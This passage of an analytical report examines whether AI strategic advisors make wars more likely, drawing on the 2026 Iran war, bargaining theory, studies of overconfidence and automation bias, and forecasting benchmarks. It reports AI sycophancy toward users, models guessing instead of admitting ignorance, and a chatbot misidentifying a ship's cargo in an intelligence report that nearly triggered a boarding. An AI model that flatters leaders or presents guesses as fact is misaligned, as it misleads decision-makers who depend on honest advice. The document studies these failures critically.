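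About a week before the war, the National Intelligence Council also concluded that even a large-scale assault was unlikely to topple Iran's government. The Times of Israel, citing the Washington Post, reports that the White House would not say whether Trump received this assessment. Either way, Ratcliffe had told him much the same.

General Dan Caine, the top American military officer, warned Trump about the Strait of Hormuz in several briefings. According to a Wall Street Journal report carried by To Vima, Caine said that officials had long expected Iran to close it with mines, drones and missiles. Trump told his team that Iran would probably give in first, and that the military could handle the problem if it didn't.

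*War games and warnings on Strait of Hormuz went unheeded by Trump* (2026), another New York Times report, published in the Philadelphia Inquirer, quotes former officials who took part in years of American war games and repeatedly concluded that Iran would respond to a major attack by closing the strait. Pentagon planners seem to have been less accurate about how Iran would close it. They assumed that Iran would lay so many mines that its own tankers could not get through either, which helps explain why Secretary of State Marco Rubio had called closure "economic suicide". Iran instead relied mainly on missiles and cheap drones, and kept shipping its own oil until the United States imposed a blockade in April.

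The American attack also removed one of Iran's reasons for restraint. In 2011 Iran threatened to close the strait but backed down after President Obama warned of a severe military response. Dennis Ross, who worked for Obama, concluded that Iran would not risk its leaders' survival over the strait. In 2026 the United States killed Supreme Leader Khamenei on the first day and called for the government to fall. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, thinks this is why Iran closed the strait. Killing Khamenei was probably the greatest success of the opening attack, but it also seems to have made the closure, the war's most costly consequence, more likely.

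It is less clear who, if anyone, told Trump that the war would be short. He publicly forecast four to five weeks. The accounts trace his confidence mainly to two earlier operations. Iran had responded weakly when he bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and American commandos had captured Venezuela's president in January 2026 without losing anyone. Caine warned that a long campaign would use up scarce missile interceptors, but he also said that the United States had an almost unlimited supply of cheap guided bombs and could strike for weeks. Trump apparently thought that the supply of bombs offset the shortage of interceptors. But Caine was describing how long the United States could keep bombing, not how long Iran would keep fighting.

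These accounts rely heavily on anonymous officials, who had an interest in being remembered as sceptics once the war went badly. But several newspapers reported the main warnings, and the White House says Trump knew Iran would try to block the strait.

### Did AI predict a quick victory?

Neither of the detailed accounts of the decision mentions an AI forecast, but several other articles do. Dawn's *Costly reliance* (2026), an opinion column, claims that AI models run before the war predicted that Iran's government would fall quickly, that Iran would leave the Strait of Hormuz open and that the war would last only a few days. It cites only unnamed "news reports". Elektrine's *Was the Iran War caused by AI psychosis?* reposts an unsourced passage which adds that AI models forecast "a 12-hour securing of the Strait of Hormuz".

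There is no public primary evidence for these claims, such as a document, a named witness or a model's output. The supposed AI predictions closely resemble what Netanyahu told Trump and what Trump expected, so the writers may have attributed people's forecasts to AI.

The best-sourced report, from the Wall Street Journal, makes the weaker claim that Central Command used Claude for "intelligence assessments, target identification and simulating battle scenarios". *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) places this use during the strikes, while The Soufan Center (2026) places it in the lead-up to them. Neither describes what the simulations showed or whether Trump heard about them. A simulated battle might test whether aircraft can get past air defences without addressing whether a government will survive the bombing. If Claude contributed to the intelligence assessments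 that reached Trump, it contributed to warnings that turned out to be right.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) provides some evidence of what publicly available models would have predicted. The study tested several models at 11 points between 27 February and 6 March, giving them only the news published before each point. It asked 42 questions with checkable answers, along with broader ones about where the war was heading. On the eve of the attack, the models generally predicted that war was close. But GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Flash also rated it likely that the United States would choose sanctions or diplomacy instead, which is hard to reconcile with their other answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave more consistent answers, arguing that the American build-up had made it hard for Trump to retreat.

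After Khamenei's death, the models did not assume that his government would collapse. They reasoned that an untested successor would need to look strong and might therefore escalate. At first they expected the conflict to be contained quickly, much as Trump did, but they shifted towards predicting a longer war as the news came in. The comparison with Trump's advisers is loose, because the models had no secret intelligence and Li and colleagues did not ask them before the war whether the government would fall. In an anecdote told after the attack, one reader of an essay on the war says that he asked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, roughly that question just beforehand and that it put the odds at "basically zero".

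In May, during the war, The Economist's *Cloudy, with a chance of revolt* (2026) asked a forecasting system built by RAND, an American think tank, how likely the government was to collapse or be replaced by the end of the year. The system estimated a 20 per cent chance, higher than many experts would have given. Like the public models, it did not use classified intelligence.

### Explanations for the result

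The American military says AI gave it a real advantage. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by an Air Force officer, reports Cooper's claims that AI cut tasks from hours or days to seconds and that his forces met their objectives in under 40 days. The head of Air Force special operations said warnings of threats now reached cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 or 30 minutes. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, partly agrees. He told Fortune (2026) that strikes of this speed and volume would have been impossible, or almost impossible, without AI.

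But Cooper measured success by how far his forces had degraded Iran's ability to threaten its region, and Trump's aims went well beyond that. In *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war*, Price (2026) found that Iran's navy was largely gone, but that its roughly 440 kilograms of enriched uranium were still thought to lie under the bombed sites. Iran could still attack ships. Reopening a strait that had been open before the war had become a main American goal.

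Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the targeting systems mostly did their job of producing as many valuable targets as possible, but that leaders "have conflated speed/scale with military victory". Some of Trump's statements fit this view. On 11 March he told Axios (2026) that there was "practically nothing left" to target, and the same day he told a crowd in Kentucky, "We've won." However, Trump was confident of a quick win before the first strike, so Feldstein's explanation fits how Trump ran the war better than it fits his decision to start it.

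Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI, argued in April that AI had helped with operations but not with strategy (*In the Iran war, it looks like AI helped with operations*). He gives three reasons to expect this: language models lack a robust understanding of the world, handle new situations badly, and tend to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy). His evidence about the war itself is a diplomat's remark, paraphrased from memory, that the United States had "presumably" used AI in its strategy. If it had not, the war did not test AI's strategic judgment. Li and colleagues' results also count somewhat against his second reason. On the first day of the war, several models' answers correctly treated Iran's mild response in June 2025 as a poor guide to what it would do this time, whereas Trump had taken it as a good one.

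Defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) argues in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling* that strategic bombing failed yet again, even with AI's help, and criticises the Air Force's obsession with tempo. At about 500 targets a day in the opening weeks, people had just under three minutes to consider each one. The Air Force's goal of 1,000 targets an hour would leave less than four seconds. Caine told lawmakers that "air power has its limits", according to a CNN report in Egypt Independent. Pollack estimates that reopening the strait by force would take at least one Army division on Iran's coast, searching almost door to door for boats, missiles and drones. If they are right, a better targeting system would only have made the campaign reach the limits of air power sooner.

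Just Security's *When Warning Loses to Permission* blames Trump, arguing that the intelligence agencies gave accurate warnings but he preferred voices that made war sound manageable. This explanation fits the reporting on the decision to attack better than the theories about AI do, although Trump did not ignore his analysts altogether. He was most interested in killing Iran's leaders and dismantling its forces, the aims they had called achievable. His mistake was to expect Iran to give in once he had achieved them. Arquilla's argument helps explain why more bombing did not correct that mistake.

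### What the war can show about advisor gaps

The known gap in AI between the two sides was mostly in targeting. No report describes the two governments consulting rival AI systems about their chances, and the people who gave Trump the best forecasts were intelligence officers and generals. The war is therefore weak evidence about whether unequal AI advice makes war more likely. It is stronger evidence that a side can be extremely good at finding targets and still misjudge how its enemy will respond, as happened in several earlier wars.

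Even AI's effect on targeting is hard to isolate. American and Israeli aircraft soon flew over Iran largely unchallenged, and the two countries would have had a huge advantage in aircraft, bombs and satellites without it. Iran's most effective reply was to fire missiles and drones at tankers, which required no comparable AI. In the bargaining model's terms, AI may have raised America's chance of winning battles, but the tanker attacks raised the cost of the war.

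The decision to attack involved some preventive-war reasoning. Netanyahu argued that delay would let Iran build more missiles and make its nuclear program harder to attack. Everyone present knew that Iran could build missiles and drones faster and more cheaply than the United States could build interceptors. They feared a shift in the balance of weapons, and no account mentions a temporary lead in AI as a reason to strike.

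A short-lived information advantage affected the timing of the war. In late February the Americans and Israelis learned that Khamenei would meet other leaders above ground in daylight, and Netanyahu urged Trump to move fast. Trump's negotiators had just told him that they could probably get some kind of deal, but that it would take months. Trump had effectively decided on war weeks earlier, so the intelligence about the meeting seems to have affected when he attacked more than whether he did. An AI advisor that found such openings more often could put similar pressure on a government that was still undecided.

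The war gives little support to the idea that a visible imbalance calms rivals. The United States had bombed Iran only eight months earlier, but Iran still rejected an offer of free nuclear fuel, which was meant to test whether it needed to enrich its own uranium. One refusal is not conclusive, and although Iran could see the military imbalance, it had no obvious way of knowing how much AI contributed to it.

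Outsiders cannot easily tell either. The Pentagon set a July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, but Kane and Chaudhry report that it missed the deadline and has not disclosed the projects' status.

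## Do leaders trust their own advisors too much?

The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* (1973) that wars usually begin when two countries disagree about which of them is stronger. Leaders on both sides have often gone to war expecting to win quickly. This is called mutual optimism, and at least one side must be wrong. An AI strategic advisor could reduce mutual optimism by estimating leaders' odds more accurately, but it could also add to it if leaders trust the advisor more than its record justifies.

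In the bargaining model, no deal exists when the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1 plus both sides' costs. If war costs each side 0.1, estimates of 0.7 and 0.6 rule out a deal, because A insists on 0.6 of the prize and B on 0.5. Estimates of 0.6 and 0.55 cannot both be right either, but the two sides could still agree, since together they insist on only 0.95. (War can start at these lower levels of optimism too, if one side gambles on a low offer, as in the example of learning in secret.)

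### Whether two rational rivals can both stay confident

Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argued that mutual optimism would not lead rational leaders to fight. In their model, war happens only if both sides choose it, because either side can settle instead. A government that sees its rival choose war therefore learns that the rival has encouraging information, and lowers its estimate of its own chances of winning.

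Slantchev and Tarar (2011), in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, replied that this result depends on assuming that either side can impose peace. In the usual model, one side makes a demand without knowing how strong its rival is, and the rival can only accept or fight. Rational states can then go to war through mutual optimism. This model seems closer to most crises, because a government facing an ultimatum cannot accept a moderate settlement that nobody has offered. But a rational government should still treat its rival's firmness as evidence.

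Both papers assume that the two governments start from the same beliefs and differ only in what they have learned since. For this to hold with AI advisors, the governments would have to agree on how reliable each side's system is, and rivals may well disagree.

Suppose the stronger side is sure to win a war, either side is equally likely to be the stronger, and each government's advisor identifies the stronger side correctly 70 per cent of the time. Each advisor picks its own side as the stronger. At first each government puts its chance of winning at 0.7, which rules out a deal if each would lose a tenth of the value in dispute by fighting. But each can infer from its rival's firmness that the rival's advisor gave the opposite answer. If both accept that the two advisors are equally accurate, the reports cancel out, both governments return to 0.5, and they can settle.

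Now suppose that each government thinks its own advisor is right 80 per cent of the time and its rival's only 60 per cent. The rival's opposing report then lowers each government's estimate only from 0.80 to 0.73. The two estimates add up to about 1.45, so no deal is possible, even though each side knows what the other's advisor concluded. Much less overconfidence would also prevent a deal. If each government correctly rates its rival's advisor at 70 per cent, it need only believe that its own is right about 78 per cent of the time.

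In this example, a real gap between the advisors does no harm if both sides acknowledge it. If they agree that A's advisor is right 80 per cent of the time and B's 60 per cent, A puts its chance of winning at 0.73, B puts its own at 0.27, and they can settle. Disagreement about the gap can prevent a settlement. A reputation for better AI could encourage such disagreement by giving a government an easy reason to dismiss its rival's confidence as the product of inferior software. That would be a mistake if the confidence came from something else, such as the rival's knowledge of how hard its own soldiers would fight.

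### How sure officials are

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners, nearly all on courses for future senior staff. They made 63,130 estimates of the chance that a statement was true, for example that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When they gave a statement a 90 per cent chance of being true, it was true only 57 per cent of the time. Even when they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time.

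Friedman also calculated the officials' Brier scores, the average squared error of their estimates, so lower is better. Answering 50 per cent to every question would score 0.250. The average official scored 0.280, and 68 per cent of them did worse than 0.250. The officials could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but they lost that advantage by being too certain.

They also tended to believe whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The two average answers should add up to 100 per cent, but across 280 such pairs of questions they came to 110. If A's staff ask whether A would win a war while B's staff ask whether B would, a bias of that size would make their estimates add up to 1.10 even if both staffs had the same information. In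 the example above, the costs of war leave room for a deal as long as the estimates exceed 1 by less than 0.2, and this bias takes up half of that margin. If both sides' costs together came to less than 0.1, the bias alone would rule out a deal.

A little training helped. Officials who first spent about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier participants had been scored 0.274 on average, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). They would still have done better by answering 50 per cent to every question.

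These were quick survey answers, and governments do not usually decide to go to war so quickly. Other researchers scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them too cautious. Careful procedures may therefore remove much of the overconfidence. Friedman replies that first impressions anchor later analysis, and that senior leaders often rely on those impressions anyway. George W. Bush's administration, for example, made little systematic effort to assess the long-term risks of invading Iraq and assumed that it could easily stabilise the country.

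### Confidence and the decision to attack

*Overconfidence in Wargames* (Johnson et al., 2006) tested whether overconfident people are more likely to fight. About 200 people predicted how well they would do, then played the leaders of fictional countries in a dispute over diamonds. They expected to do better than they did, and the more overconfident players were more likely to attack. But the experiment did not control how confident the players were, so it cannot show that overconfidence caused the attacks. Aggressive people may also tend to be confident.

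The political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs a war-gaming program at the Hoover Institution, found something similar with a new technology, cyber weapons. *Neither Pandora's box nor a panacea* describes games that put players on the brink of nuclear war with no clear way to win or back down. Some players received a cyber weapon that could attack the enemy's nuclear command system. The rules stated that nobody knew how much it would disrupt or for how long, but players dismissed the uncertainty and used it. Overrating such weapons made them more likely to strike first at nuclear arsenals, and players who knew little about nuclear strategy were the most tempted.

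Schneider fears that new leaders without much military experience will put similar faith in an AI forecast of an easy victory. The games are only indirect evidence for that, because the players overrated a weapon, not advice. But the games do suggest that leaders may be least critical of an advisor when every other option looks bad, which is also when a mistake would be most dangerous.

### Following a machine's advice

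Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, is easier to measure in simple tasks. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received a suggestion, sometimes deliberately wrong, from either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

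On the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. The advice was right in about half of those rounds. When it was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, according to the study's statistical model. The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested a source was, changing their answers nearly twice as often when they believed it had been tested extensively, whether it was a person or a machine.

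Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected *correct* AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, which would make distrust a bigger problem than excessive trust. That figure probably exaggerates the distrust. For the cadets, it is based on 516 rounds, about as many as all the easy rounds in which they received AI advice, so it seems to include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer and the cadet had nothing to change.

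Distrust can also be deadly. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

The cadets' results are encouraging for trained officers, but heads of government don't get that training. In an earlier version of the experiment, with 9,000 adults, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) found that people who knew a little about AI were the most likely to trust it too much, while those who knew a lot judged it more accurately. A president who has used a chatbot for a few months may belong to the first group. The cadets could also check the advice by looking at the aircraft again, but a leader can't check a forecast of war that way.

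A better advisor may make automation bias worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made more automation bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. As an invented example, suppose a mediocre advisor is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and its wary users catch 15 of the errors. A better advisor is wrong in only 10, but its users have learned to trust it and catch only 3. The better-advised side then acts on 7 wrong answers and the worse-advised side on 5. The advantage of having a better advisor could therefore disappear, or even reverse, by the time leaders act on the advice.

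### Flattery and guessing

The flattery that Yarhi-Milo fears repeats a leader's own view, whereas automation bias leads people to accept advice that differs from theirs. Such sycophancy arises partly because developers train models on people's ratings of the models' answers. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one.

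*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In experiments with about 1,600 participants, some of whom discussed a real quarrel from their own lives, those who used a flattering model became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that model more and rated its answers as better. These findings may not carry over to a president handling a border dispute, who has staff who can object. But if people trust flattery more than honest advice, leaders may not notice the problem and switch to a better system.

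Flattery could create mutual optimism even between governments that share all their information and use the same model. Suppose an unbiased estimate gives each side an even chance of winning. If the model raises the figure by 0.11 for whichever side is asking, the two estimates add up to 1.22, and no deal is possible when the losses from war are 0.1 for each side. However, sycophancy does not always favour war, because a leader looking for reasons to avoid one would get them.

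Schneider expects the problem to be worst in authoritarian states, where a ruler who distrusts his generals may replace their advice with that of an AI system designed to defer to him. But generals who fear for their careers or their lives already tell such rulers what they want to hear. Even a somewhat sycophantic model might be an improvement on them, unless its developers also fear the ruler and make it just as deferential.

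Models also mislead by guessing. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often they guess on factual questions that they cannot answer correctly. In November 2026, the rate was 59 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In October, it was 50 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 per cent for Gemini 4 Argon.

Suppose two models each answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly. One guesses on 59 per cent of the remaining 30 and gets about 18 wrong, so a fifth of its assertions are false. The other guesses on only 4 per cent, which produces about one wrong answer and 29 responses of "I don't know". A government that compared them only by their number of correct answers would rate them equally. The test covers settled facts, though, and a model that responds "I don't know" to such questions may still be overconfident about a rival's intentions.

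### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program. CNN first reported the incident in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command had asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with intercepted signals and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to help write this up in the usual format, and the report went out to commanders.

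Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were in the air, when officials looked more closely at the evidence and called off the operation. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* instead says an analyst discovered the problem. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* agrees with Schuler that officials found the error when they reviewed the report, and adds that the analyst had missed it. It also says that, according to CNN's sources, similar mistakes had happened before.

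The whole account rests on four anonymous sources. Central Command did not immediately comment, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), and CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Three Democratic senators have asked inspectors general to investigate, but the material the senators released does not independently establish what went wrong, according to IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026).

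One of CNN's sources said that the false report "almost started a war", which is probably too strong. In 1993 the United States insisted that another Chinese ship, the *Yinhe*, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none, and China was furious but did not fight. The case also shows that people can make this kind of mistake without AI. But the *Yinhe* dispute lasted for weeks, and the search took place by agreement. An armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much more likely to lead to shooting.

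The commanders may not have known they were trusting an AI system, since the report looked like any other. In the experiments, by contrast, participants knew which suggestions came from an algorithm. The experts whom Chivvis and Kavanagh offered an imaginary AI assistant were wary of it, but they could not have been if its conclusions had reached them under an analyst's name.

Fear of an advisor gap may make such errors more likely. According to The Jerusalem Post, officials justify the rapid adoption of AI by saying that the United States cannot afford to fall behind China or another adversary. Meanwhile, different parts of the government have adopted different tools under different safety standards. A state that rushes to adopt AI because it fears being worse advised than its rival may get worse advice as a result.

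### Whether an AI advisor can challenge a leader

AI can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had believers in conspiracy theories discuss them with a model instructed to argue against the theories. Belief fell by about a fifth on average and was still lower two months later. In *AI-Augmented Predictions* (2024), Schoenegger and colleagues found that people who could consult a strong AI assistant made forecasts at least 24 per cent more accurate than people with a weaker model that offered no predictions. Forecasts improved even when the strong assistant was deliberately overconfident.

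Friedman's results suggest that two minutes of reading about overconfidence improves officials' estimates, so an AI advisor could give them a similar reminder with every forecast. It could also ask them to estimate both sides' chances of winning, and point out when the two add up to more than 100 per cent.

In all these experiments, however, researchers decided how participants would get help. In a government, the leader or a loyal aide may write the advisor's instructions, choose the questions and decide who sees the answers. An advisor told to find flaws in a plan, like the agents in Thunderforge, is more likely to restrain a leader than one told to make the plan work. It also matters whether the leader has already decided. Trump heard accurate human warnings before attacking Iran, and the same warnings from a machine might have made no difference.

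A leader who consults an advisor alone can also keep asking until they get the answer they want. If a model gives an optimistic forecast one time in five, a leader who asks ten times has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one. This is harder if the whole cabinet sees every answer, or if an independent office asks the questions and keeps a record. A short crisis may leave no time for such checks, and in the ship case, an operation went a long way before anyone examined the advice.

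How much a leader should trust an AI advisor depends on how accurate and well calibrated its past forecasts have been. A leader who distrusts every forecast will ignore the advisor even when it correctly warns that the country would lose a war. A government that has never checked the advisor's record can judge it only by impression, and a fluent, agreeable system makes a good impression even when its forecasts are poor.

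## Can the quality of an advisor be measured in time?

To know how far to trust its AI strategic advisor, a government needs a record of how the advisor's forecasts turned out. A weather service can build such a record in months. But wars are rare, and a forecast of what another government will do over the next decade takes a decade to check. By then the government will probably have replaced the advisor. Under the Pentagon's 30-day deadline for adopting new models, for instance, the model in use will usually have almost no record of this kind.

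### Scoring a forecast

The Brier score, which Friedman used to grade officials, measures how far a forecaster's probabilities were from what happened. An event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and each forecast's score is the squared difference between that number and the stated probability. If an advisor gives an attack an 80 per cent chance and the attack comes, the forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If the attack doesn't come, it scores 0.8² = 0.64. The Brier score is the average of these scores, and lower is better.

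The score also separates advisors that are equally accurate but differ in calibration. In the earlier example of two advisors that are each right eight times in ten, the one that gives its picks an 80 per cent chance scores 0.16. The one that is always certain scores 0.20, because it gets a perfect 0 eight times and the worst possible 1 twice.

Comparing scores can mislead if the advisors answered different questions. If one crisis in a hundred leads to war, an advisor that always rules war out will score 0.01, which looks very good even though the advisor never warns of war.

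### How many forecasts a comparison takes

Suppose that two advisors answer the same questions, and that in the long run one would score 0.18 and the other 0.20. The better one will still do worse on many individual questions. If the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, the number of questions it takes to tell them apart is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.2² / 0.02² ≈ 780.

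The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between two equally good advisors to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference if it is real. A government that can check 20 important forecasts a year would need 39 years to check enough of them.

A government can detect bigger differences much sooner. Telling 0.18 from 0.25 takes about 64 questions, or a little over three years. The government can therefore find out fairly quickly that an advisor is bad, but it may never learn which of two good advisors is better.

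One remedy is to ask far more questions. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes forecasting questions and checks the answers automatically. Earlier systems relied on regularly published data, such as weather and stock prices. But an advisor that misjudges one side's morale will get many questions about the same war wrong, so its results on those questions are correlated. If the correlation between any two results is 0.1, a hundred questions provide about as much evidence as nine independent ones.

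### Forecasts that change what happens

A government may also act on a forecast and so prevent the event. Suppose an advisor puts the chance of an attack at 80 per cent, the government reinforces the border, and the enemy doesn't attack. The advisor's Brier score, where lower is better, is 0.64. An advisor that put the chance at 10 per cent would score 0.01, although a government that relied on its forecast would have left the border exposed. The outcome alone doesn't show whether the enemy would have attacked a weaker border.

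Advice against starting a war is even harder to check, because a leader who follows it doesn't fight. The wars leaders start will tend to be those with overly favourable forecasts. Suppose a country's true chance of winning is 0.55, its advisor is equally likely to report 0.45 or 0.65, and its leader attacks only on hearing 0.65. The advisor is right on average, but it will have overstated the chance of winning by 0.1 in every war the leader starts. A leader who is about to attack should therefore expect the forecast to be too optimistic, even if the advisor's overall record shows no bias.

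### What happened when researchers scored intelligence forecasts

Intelligence agencies seldom measure the accuracy of their forecasts. According to Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, analysts rarely state numerical probabilities, agencies don't routinely track whether the events they forecast occurred, and some people may be nervous about what a scorecard would show. One exception was a Canadian strategic intelligence unit whose analysts gave numerical probabilities for most of their forecasts. Mandel and Barnes scored 1,514 of these forecasts from reports written between 2005 and 2011.

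The analysts did very well. Their average Brier score was 0.074, and 94 per cent of their forecasts pointed to the right outcome. If they had given every event the same probability, equal to the share of events that happened, they would have scored 0.24. Their main fault was underconfidence, especially on difficult or important questions. Under Mandel and Barnes's correction, a forecast of 75 per cent becomes about 90 per cent. Applying it cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. An agency can make this kind of correction only if it has recorded its forecasts and their outcomes.

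*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* suggests that the underconfidence comes from training. Agencies teach analysts to beware of overconfidence but almost entirely ignore the opposite error, so analysts may become more hesitant about everything. An AI advisor could develop the same fault if its developers penalised it only for overconfidence.

The Canadian results don't show that analysts can foresee wars. One of the forecasts gave a 10 per cent chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months, and forecasts like that usually score well. Mandel and Barnes also had to leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because the outcomes were unclear, though including them raised the score only to 0.090. A second study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2017), examined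 3,622 forecasts, 2,013 of which used words that could be converted into numbers. These forecasts were again well calibrated and underconfident.

American records are smaller. Nicholas Miller's study of nuclear proliferation covers 199 judgments by US intelligence. In the example above, 199 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.04 between two advisors, but not a difference of 0.02.

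Stastny and Lehner (2018) compared American intelligence reports with a prediction market on a classified network, where analysts could bet on events. On 99 questions, the market scored 0.188 and the reports 0.252 (lower is better). To score the reports, five analysts read them and estimated the probability each one implied. Mandel (2019) objects that these analysts had just written down their own forecasts, which probably influenced their estimates. Those forecasts scored 0.194, about as well as the market. The five analysts also differed greatly in skill, with average scores from 0.145 to 0.362, so a report's score depended partly on who had read it.

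A government can avoid that difficulty by making its AI advisor state probabilities, but it would still need a large sample, which may have to be larger than the earlier example suggests. Mandel's statistics imply that the difference between the market and the reports had a standard deviation of about 0.31, rather than 0.2. With that much variation, it would take about 1,900 questions to tell 0.18 from 0.20, or 95 years at 20 questions a year.

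### AI against expert forecasters in 2026

The best AI forecasters caught up with the best human ones in 2026, at least on questions that resolve within weeks or months. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reported that superforecasters still led the best models in the spring by 0.017 Brier points, or roughly a year of AI progress. In July, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters.

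The test has two kinds of question. Computers generate "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures, such as share prices and counts of armed clashes. AI systems matched superforecasters on these in May. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. By July, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on these.

The comparison relies on superforecasters' predictions that the Forecasting Research Institute last collected in 2024. The institute uses statistics to adjust for the difficulty of questions asked since then. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* argues that this compares improving machines with a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time.

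Another objection, which matters more for rival states, is that a system could score very well on market questions by copying the current market price, which forecasters can see. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that none of the 527 forecasters ForecastBench had tested by 11 August had demonstrably beaten that price, after allowing for the number of tests. A price that everyone can see gives neither side an advantage, and it doesn't reflect secret information such as a general's intercepted messages.

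The forecasting website Metaculus runs tournaments in which AI systems answer the same new questions as human professionals, without seeing the professionals' answers. The table shows how a team of the best AI systems scored against a team of professionals. A negative score means the professionals won.

| Tournament | AI team's score | Was the professionals' lead statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
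| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The summer result, published on 1 December in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), is very close to a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. The questions cover many subjects, including geopolitics, but typical ones in the spring were how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file to sell shares by mid-March.

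The tournaments also show that a track record takes a long time to become informative. The AI team's score fell from late 2024 to the middle of 2025, even though models were improving. Metaculus points out that the team's true level could have been about −15 throughout, with luck causing the differences. In the spring of 2026, the two teams answered 99 of the same questions, and the margin of error for the difference between their scores ran from −4.87 to 2.37. With that much variation, confirming a true gap of 1.25 points would take about 1,650 questions, or nearly 17 tournaments of the same size.

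### From short questions to long ones

None of these tests covers the long-range questions that matter most in a decision for war. Every question in the spring tournament resolved between January and May, and a new system can join ForecastBench's main leaderboard 50 days after submitting its forecasts. Mandel and Barnes found no loss of accuracy in Canadian forecasts that extended more than six months ahead, but their data stopped at about a year, and few strategic questions are resolved by then.

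The best evidence on longer periods comes from Philip Tetlock and colleagues, who scored forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where expertise gave no advantage even over shorter periods. Skill at short-range forecasting therefore seems to extend to only some long-range questions. The study tested human forecasters, and today's AI systems won't have a 25-year record until about 2051.

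A decision for war also depends on conditional forecasts of what the enemy will do if attacked, and how that differs from what it will do otherwise. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier and found that AI systems did significantly worse on them than on ordinary ones. Experts there expect gradual improvement but still rate AI below the top superforecasters on this skill. Even a perfect record on conditional questions would not show that an advisor can tell cause from correlation. If wars that begin with a surprise attack tend to go well for the attacker, surprise may be the reason, or leaders may attempt it only against weak enemies. Nobody can rerun a war without the surprise to find out.

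### Tests that do not wait for the future

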